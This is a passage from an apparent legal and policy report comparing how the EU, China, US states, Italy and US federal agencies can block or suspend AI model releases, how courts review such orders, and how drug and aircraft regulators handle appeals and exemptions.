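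Judgment usually takes well over a year, and suing does not suspend the order. Ashgrove would therefore also ask the president of the General Court for interim relief, under Articles 278 and 279 of the treaty. It would have to show that its case is not obviously without merit, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that the balance of interests is in its favour. The first requirement is easier to meet than the American test, under which a company must show that it will probably win. Applications usually fail on the second, because the court treats lost money as reparable unless the loss threatens the company's survival or does lasting damage to its market position.

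Amazon's experience with another EU law shows how hard it is to keep such relief. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended a duty on Amazon to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but held that the public interest in the law outweighed it. A credible claim that a model endangers public safety could surely outweigh such harm too.

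The Court of Justice of the European Union has wider powers over fines. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, so a company that appeals could end up paying more.

### China's review of public AI services

China's rules apply mainly to services. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

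A company with its own model submits documents to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them and passes them to the national office. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler local registration. Although Chinese law calls the main procedure a filing, in practice a company waits for clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, kept Ernie Bot in limited testing from March 2023 until the regulator cleared it at the end of August.

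The company tests its own model, or hires someone to do so, and officials check the results. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 set these pass marks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
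- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The last rule prevents a company from passing by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics or history. The 31 risks include undermining state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and stolen trade secrets. The scored tests barely cover hacking and biological weapons, which dominate the American debate. US officials could therefore want to stop a model that passes in China, and could just as easily accept one that fails there.

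The regulator publishes the names of services that pass, 302 by the end of 2024, but not those it rejects. A company that fails can change its model and try again. If it launches without clearance, officials can order it to correct the violation or suspend the service. If the service is based abroad, they can have access from China blocked.

The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure, so a company must use general administrative law. It can ask for reconsideration within 60 days of a decision, and it can ordinarily sue within six months. Both routes require a decision to contest, and a company may never get one if officials keep returning its application with questions. Few companies would want to sue a regulator whose approval they will need for their next model, and there seems to be no well-known case of an AI developer doing so.

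The Interim Measures exclude companies and researchers that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights therefore doesn't have to file, but anyone who uses those weights to build a public service in mainland China does. This means China can keep a chatbot from its own public while the underlying open-weight model circulates abroad.

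### What three US states can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before or with each new release. No official has to approve the report, but if a company doesn't publish one, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

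New York came closer to creating a power to stop releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The attorney general could have sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025).

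The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped both the prohibition and the injunction clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original article with duties much like California's. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

Under the final New York law, from January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. The law gives officials no express power to reject a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Ignoring the rule for a year would cost a company $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings it under the law.

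Illinois copied this rule. When Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, Illinois also became the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in January 2028. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor reports on whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but does not decide whether a model is safe to release, and a bad report does not delay a release.

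| | In force | Before or at release | Maximum penalty | Express power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a transparency report | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a report; have a disclosure statement on file | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | No |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Publish a report; have a disclosure statement on file | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | No |

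All three laws also penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. If Ashgrove promised in its framework not to release any model that could help build a biological weapon, and released one anyway, the attorney general could sue. This is the closest any of the laws comes to forbidding a dangerous release, but Ashgrove writes the promise itself and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

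A state might still get an injunction under another law. New York's Executive Law, for example, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. Ashgrove would reply that legislators removed an injunction clause from the RAISE Act, so they can hardly have wanted courts to grant one under another law. Even if the attorney general won, the natural remedy would be an order to publish the missing report or file the missing statement. A judge might halt a release until the company did so, but the paperwork would take only an afternoon.

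Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers are unlikely to run separate models for separate states. That may be true of disclosure, but the laws give no state official the power to stop a release. A federal official who wanted to stop one would still find useful information in the reports the laws require.

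### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to block ChatGPT three years before the Commission gained its new powers. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI agreed to check users' ages, explain its use of data more clearly and let people object to it.

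Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured how each group's activity changed after the block, so that anything affecting all three countries would cancel out. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered. Other measures of their output showed no significant change, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

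The 50% figure comes from the first version of the study, which Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The new version added Spain, covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their output, though Italians closed fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that it had distracted them. Citing the block as proof that losing a model cripples a country's programmers therefore means relying on a superseded result.

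The evidence on evasion comes from the first paper. It examines interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. It uses data from across the EU to estimate what both would have been in Italy without the block.

| Measure | Estimated effect in Italy |
| --- | --- |
| Google searches about VPNs, first working day | Up 52.2 points on a 100-point scale |
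| The same searches, average over the working week | Up 20.6 points |
| Users of Tor through unlisted entry points, average over the week | Up about 9% |
| Users of Tor through ordinary entry points, average over the week | No significant change |

The search figures show a sharp rise in interest in VPNs that faded within days. Google scales them to the volume of searches in the country and period, so they do not mean that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky take the decline in searches as a sign that people found a way round the block, but people who gave up would also have stopped searching. They had no daily figures for VPN use, and Tor is a niche tool. The study is good evidence that many people immediately looked for a way past the block, but much weaker evidence of how many succeeded.

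Employers probably limited evasion too. In the later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also stayed available throughout the block, so some programmers had little reason to evade it.

Users can get round a territorial block with a VPN because the model is still running elsewhere. A withdrawal under Article 93 would have the same weakness. The June order against Anthropic did not, because the company switched its models off worldwide. A territorial block may be enough for an authority that only wants to keep a model out of hospitals and banks, even if some individuals get round it. Evasion is a serious problem for an authority that fears a few skilled attackers, since they are the people most likely to manage it.

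### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante acted again in January 2025, against the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. It asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

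OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted to return to the Italian market and accepted the Garante's authority. A company that denies this authority has little reason to negotiate, and the regulator then depends on others, such as app stores and internet providers, to enforce the block. Even after a store removes an app, it stays on phones where it is already installed.

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, R1, ten days before the order. The Garante's order concerned what DeepSeek did with Italians' data. It did not forbid people in Italy to download R1 and run it on their own machines, which was arguably better for privacy because DeepSeek would receive no data. If the Garante had wanted to keep the model's abilities out of Italy, its order would have come too late.

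## What courts can review, and how quickly

No US court has ruled on the June order against Anthropic's models. A company that challenges such an order can ask a judge whether the agency had the power to issue it, whether officials followed the required procedure, whether the evidence was good enough, and whether the Constitution forbids it. The company can raise all four questions against most agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as Ashgrove could in the invented case. If the order is an export control, however, the company can barely dispute the evidence, and it must meet a much harder test on power and procedure.

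### How export law narrows review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts officials' actions under it from most of the APA, including the rules on notice and the whole chapter on court review. Both grounds in Lutnick's letter fall within the exemption. Courts therefore can't review whether the order was "arbitrary and capricious" or suspend it under the APA, but they can still issue injunctions under their general powers.

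This hurts developers most when they dispute the government's factual findings. Even a judge who agreed with Anthropic that Commerce had badly overestimated the seriousness of the Amazon bypass could not have cancelled the order for that reason alone.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite the exemption. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. A company can also argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that this argument rarely succeeds. The agency must have gone entirely beyond its powers and broken a specific prohibition in the statute. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel tried this argument after Commerce restricted exports to it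 over alleged forced labour. It sought a preliminary injunction to suspend the restriction during the case, but the request was refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2022 because it saw no clear violation of the statute.

Anthropic's best claim of this kind would have been that section 4817 covers only technology the government has already identified. Commerce could reply that failing to meet a precondition doesn't violate a prohibition, and that its military-intelligence ground would support the order anyway. The argument that using a model isn't exporting it might also fail here, even if it is right, because specialists disagree about it, which makes a plain violation hard to show. Under the APA, by contrast, judges decide such questions for themselves.

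Mark and Scher make a broader argument about agencies' power. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it settles a matter of great economic or political importance, and they are certain that AI licensing qualifies. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act would help, since it exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to them. Their argument is strong against a general licensing system built on old statutes, but less convincing against an order that names two models under a law that expressly lets Commerce control technology.

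Courts sometimes read bars on review narrowly. Lawfare argued that a similar bar in procurement law might protect only the Pentagon's decision to withhold its reasons, not its underlying finding about Anthropic. A challenger to an export order could argue that the exemption doesn't cover acts Congress never authorised. But a judge would have to decide whether Congress had authorised the act before knowing whether the exemption applied, and Changji Esquel's case suggests that the D.C. Circuit would simply look for a clear violation.

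### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that no company could catch up after going without such a fast-moving technology.

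A customer has to show that the government caused its loss. The order still allowed Americans to use the models, so Commerce could have argued that an all-American company lost access because Anthropic chose to switch them off for everyone. Legion was a better plaintiff than most of Anthropic's customers because its developers included Canadians working in Canada, whom the order barred directly.

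MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion said the government had exceeded: the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most US sanctions. The exemption was an obstacle to the APA claim. The sanctions claim is surprising because Lutnick's letter relied on export law, but Legion may have wanted to stop the government from turning to sanctions powers later. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 counts as "informational materials", which those powers cannot restrict.

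The court never ruled on any of this, because Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case. Legion's law firm said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit had been about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Legion might have been able to continue its suit. Courts can hear a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate fully and the same party can reasonably expect to face it again. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as short enough. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Court also let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off the list, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on. Commerce gave up none of its claimed powers in June, so Legion could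 have made a similar argument.

Legion had little reason to do so, though. A court could have declared the order unlawful, but a suit of this kind brings no compensation for lost business. Legion would have been paying lawyers to establish a principle after it had got its model back. A developer has even more reason to avoid a dispute, because it will need to deal with the department again. When asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement in which it called itself "grateful to the administration". If companies keep making these choices, the government could use the same doubtful power several times without a court ruling on whether it is lawful.

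### Prior restraint and the computer-code cases

A free-speech claim would avoid the export law's limits because it rests on the Constitution. The claim would be that the order is a prior restraint, a government act that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Legion didn't make this claim, according to SAN (2026).

Judges are most hostile to direct bans on publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, a ban is allowed only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. They know of one case where the government met that test. In 1979 a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped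 the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

Licensing can be lawful if it comes with safeguards. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law let the censors delay a film for too long and left him to start any court case. The Court ruled that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Until the court decides, the censor can hold the film back only for a short, fixed period. Later cases added that a licensing law needs clear standards.

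The June order would fail all of these requirements. It had no published standard and no end date, officials reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, and Commerce had no duty to go to court. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to defend too. But these requirements apply only if the order restricts protected speech because of its content. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system for events in a park didn't need the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials applied it regardless of what anyone planned to say.

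Three disputes over computer files come closest to the problem of AI models.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required an export licence. A district court held in 1996 that his code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed and struck down the licensing rules for lack of the *Freedman* safeguards, partly because the export law barred court review. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, regulators loosened the rules, and the suit ended without a final ruling on appeal.

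**Junger.** Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges must consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it.

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down files for making a gun with a 3D printer. The company removed them, then sued in 2015. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let it republish the files while the case continued, without deciding whether they were speech. If the court had allowed publication and the government had later won, nobody could have recalled the files.

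The same worry applies to open weights but not to hosted access, so the developer of a hosted model should get temporary relief more easily, even if its free-speech argument is no stronger.

### Weights, answers and hosted access

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, but not its weights. People write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody uses weights to explain an idea. In this respect weights resemble a program's object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel declined to protect in *Bernstein*. According to SAN, Rozenshtein also sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically.

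One objection is that a music file also can't be read without a machine, yet it clearly carries protected expression. But a music file reproduces something a musician chose to express, while no one at the developer wrote the sentences a model will produce. A better objection is that the developer shapes the model's character, including what it refuses to say. Free-speech groups supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon argued that forcing the company to change this would be "classic compelled speech", as SAN reported. That is a good argument against an order to make Claude say something, but a weaker one for a right to publish weights, because the government may be worried about what the file enables and not about any view it expresses. The case against protecting weights seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

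A model's answers are much easier to defend as speech. Mark and Scher don't think courts will treat the model as a speaker, but someone who uses one to write an article is still expressing something. Readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda, although its foreign authors had no such rights. But the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech, because neither the model nor its developer is communicating a message of its own. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's words were speech.

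With hosted access, the user receives the model's answers but not its weights, so a ban on access looks more like a restraint on speech than a ban on publishing a file does. The best plaintiff against the June order might have been a foreign student at an American university, who has free-speech rights that a customer in Paris lacks. An American who lost access could invoke the right to receive information, but would have to explain why the government was responsible for Anthropic's decision to cut off all users.

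The government would answer that it was controlling a dangerous tool, regardless of what people used it to say. If a judge accepted this, Commerce would only need to show that the order substantially served an important interest. If the judge instead thought the order targeted particular answers, such as working attack code, Commerce would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher believe that well-designed AI licensing could pass even this stricter test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach listed terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. That case helps support a rule about help with biological weapons, but it would not easily justify an order that stopped a foreign national from making even harmless requests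 of Fable 5, such as asking for a recipe.

### Seeing the government's evidence

The Fifth Amendment requires a fair process before the government takes someone's property. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied that requirement to a national security decision. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a naval training area. CFIUS, a government committee that reviews foreign investments, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the process. It ruled that Ralls was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence, and to a chance to answer that evidence. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and it did not say that the president's decision was wrong.

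Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence before it shut down Fable 5. Under *Ralls*, it could have asked for the unclassified parts of CAISI's evaluation and tried to rebut them. A developer still waiting for its first approval would have a weaker claim, because Ralls already owned what the government made it give up. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model, since the developer's right to a fair process may depend on this.

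Urgency can also justify the government acting before it hears from the company. Commerce would surely have argued this in June. A hearing three weeks after the order might have satisfied the Constitution but come too late to help the company.

### The supply-chain rulings

Anthropic's lawsuits over a different dispute with the government show how differently judges treat claims about national security. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. These laws restrict what the government and its contractors may buy, so neither designation blocked a release. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts.

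| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, because Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, because notice and a chance to respond followed promptly |
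| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's reasons closely. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought officials' conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract afterwards.

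The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation, citing tasks that Claude had refused and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks meets that standard, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries and that the ruling lets the government threaten any contractor that rejects its terms.

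Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading without rejecting it. The conflict over motive is harder to reconcile, because both courts were looking at the same events. But Lin was also reviewing a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. A disagreement about contract terms could explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it hardly explains the ban on contractors. Lin's account of the motive is therefore more convincing for that broad ban than for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

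The export law's exemption doesn't bar retaliation claims, so Anthropic could have brought one against the June order. That case would have been harder to win, because Amazon's report gave officials a reason unrelated to anything Anthropic had said, and the later request to OpenAI suggests that Anthropic was not their only concern. The choice of court would also have mattered, because the D.C. Circuit's decision binds judges in Washington but not in California.

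The D.C. ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. For now, both decisions are in force, so Anthropic remains shut out of much military work despite its win in California.

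### How long an injunction takes

Courts have occasionally ruled within 18 days, the length of the June block, but they usually take much longer. The dates for Anthropic's case in Washington come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Case | What the court did | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Supreme Court's final ruling, after the government first sought an injunction | 15 days |
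| Anthropic in California, 2026 | Preliminary injunction | 17 days |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | Refusal of a stay | 28 days |
| Changji Esquel, 2021 | Refusal of a preliminary injunction | About 3 months |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | Judgment on the whole case | 171 days |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | Judgment on the whole case | 200 days |
| Ralls, 2012–14 | Ruling on appeal | 22 months |

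If Anthropic had sued on 15 June and a judge had acted as quickly as Lin did in March, the injunction would have come on 2 July, two days after Commerce lifted the order. Legion had even less chance of a ruling in time, because the Washington district court's rules allow up to 21 days for an expedited hearing on a preliminary injunction. A request made on 23 June might not have been heard until 14 July.

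A judge can act within days by granting a temporary restraining order, which keeps the status quo for a couple of weeks until a fuller hearing. This is the only court remedy likely to arrive during an 18-day block. But to grant it, the judge would have to rule, before seeing much evidence, against an official who says that lives or national security are at stake. Courts can side with the government in such disputes, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it refused Anthropic a stay. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they gave more weight to interference with the military during a war than to what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported.

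A preliminary injunction is much more useful against a block that lasts for months. If Commerce had intended to keep Fable 5 offline until the autumn, an injunction in early July could have prevented most of the downtime. But the government could have appealed and asked a higher court to suspend the injunction, or withdrawn the order before a ruling it expected to lose.

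## Exemptions and waivers in other licensing systems

Officials can usually undo a refusal faster than a court can. US regulators of medicines, aircraft, exports and endangered species all have procedures for this, some of them decades old. How well these procedures work depends heavily on who makes the second decision and whether that person has any reason to disagree with the first decision.

### Appeals over medicines

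A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the agency refuses, it sends the company a letter listing the drug's deficiencies. The company can then appeal to the next manager above the division that refused, and the agency promises a response within 30 days, according to the FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*.

The agency mostly keeps this promise. In fiscal year 2024, 15 of its 16 responses were on time, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. But few companies appeal, and few of those win outright. From 2003 to 2014 the FDA's drug centre granted 23 of 140 appeals, or 16%. Torrente and Kaur (2018), in *Formal Dispute Resolution*, argue that this rate understates companies' success. They describe cases in which the agency formally denied an appeal but dropped its demand for another large trial, and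 the drug was then approved. By their count, seven of nine products they had recently worked on ended up with an easier path to approval. Torrente and Kaur are lawyers who sell their services in such appeals and choose cases they expect to do well, but a denial can surely still give a company most of what it wanted.

Outlook Therapeutics did get the FDA to reverse its refusal of the eye drug Lytenava. The agency had refused the drug in August 2023 and twice more in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OTLK Stock Surges After FDA Ends Decade-Long Wait For Ophthalmic Bevacizumab*. In May 2026 a more senior office decided that the evidence was good enough. Outlook Therapeutics (2026) announced that it needed no new trials and could expect a decision within 60 days of resubmitting its application. The FDA approved the drug in July.

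A senior FDA official can also overrule reviewers without an appeal from the company. In August 2026 one approved Replimune's skin-cancer treatment, Tudriqev, although the primary reviewers wanted to refuse it for a third time, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*. An outside panel had voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favor, and the official expected the company to confirm the benefit in a trial due to report in 2030. Serious disagreement inside the agency is unusual but not scandalous. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found recorded disputes over approval for 12 of the 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. The agency attached follow-up studies or safety plans to 11 of those 12.

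Still, a change of leadership may help a company more than any procedure. BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026) counted at least seven therapies that the FDA had approved, revived or reopened between March and early June, as new leaders replaced Marty Makary, the commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, the head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products. BioSpace's *FDA reverses course on Atara, Pierre Fabre’s twice-rejected cell therapy* reported that one reversal came a week after Prasad left. But the agency has also reversed itself without a change of leadership. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna in February, then agreed to review it within the month.

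A company that loses its internal appeals can request a formal hearing, but this takes much longer. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a company that applied in 2019 and spent years on the internal process before it requested a hearing.

An AI authority could easily adopt the 30-day appeal to a more senior official, as long as a lower-ranking official made the first decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter to Anthropic, so only the president could have overruled him within the executive branch. The FRONTIER Act would create the same problem by having the commerce secretary both issue the order and hold the hearing.

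### Access to unapproved medicines

Expanded access lets a seriously ill patient take an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. The patient must have no comparable treatment, the possible benefit must justify the risk, and the manufacturer must agree to supply the drug. The FDA has 30 days to object to an ordinary request and can allow an emergency one by telephone. It almost never refuses. In fiscal year 2023 it allowed 2,261 of 2,288 new single-patient applications, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

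The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening illnesses ask a manufacturer for an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission. Manufacturers have hardly used it. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for 2018 to 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024, but doesn't give the number of patients who took them. The need for FDA permission had been stopping almost nobody. Manufacturers decline requests for other reasons, such as short supply or fear of being sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The Act also doesn't override a block, because nobody can use it to supply a drug whose trials the FDA has put on hold, according to the FDA's *Right to Try*.

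A similar law for AI would probably have a much larger effect, because developers usually want to supply their models. If an agency blocked Ashgrove's model Wren, but the law let any consenting customer use it anyway, Ashgrove would sign up thousands of customers. Consent would also justify much less, because a dying patient accepts a risk to his own health, while someone using Wren to attack a hospital endangers people who have not consented.

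Emergency use authorization is a better model. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lets the health secretary, in practice the FDA, allow an unapproved product during a declared emergency. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) says that, as evidence of effectiveness, the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective". The benefits must also outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 authorizations, for products including tests, ventilators and vaccines, in the first 13 months of the COVID-19 emergency.

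A standard this low lets mistakes through. President Trump praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a possible "game changer" on 19 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it nine days later. By 24 April the agency was warning about its use, according to *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine’s Efficacy on Cable News*. *Charting the Information and Misinformation Landscape to Characterize Misinfodemics on Social Media* reports that the FDA withdrew the authorisation in June, after the drug had proved ineffective. The dates don't prove that Trump's praise caused the decision, but such a low standard makes it easy for officials to authorise a drug because a president favours it.

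### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. A manufacturer or operator that can't meet one of the rules may petition for an exemption. It must show that the exemption would serve the public interest and would either not harm safety or provide a level of safety equal to the rule's. The FAA asks for petitions 120 days before the exemption is needed and normally publishes a summary for public comment.

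The FAA's exemptions for commercial drones are the best example of this system working well. The FAA had written its rules for aircraft with a pilot on board, so between 2014 and 2016 it granted more than 5,000 exemptions to companies that wanted to film, survey or inspect with drones. It then issued a general rule that made most of the exemptions unnecessary. An AI authority that kept granting the same exemption could also write a general rule to replace it.

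Publication also gives opponents a chance to stop a bad exemption. Boeing asked the FAA to certify its 737 MAX 7 before the company had fixed an engine anti-icing system that could overheat and damage the engine's casing. Then, in January 2024, a panel blew off another MAX model in flight. A senator and pilots' unions opposed the request, and Boeing withdrew it that month.

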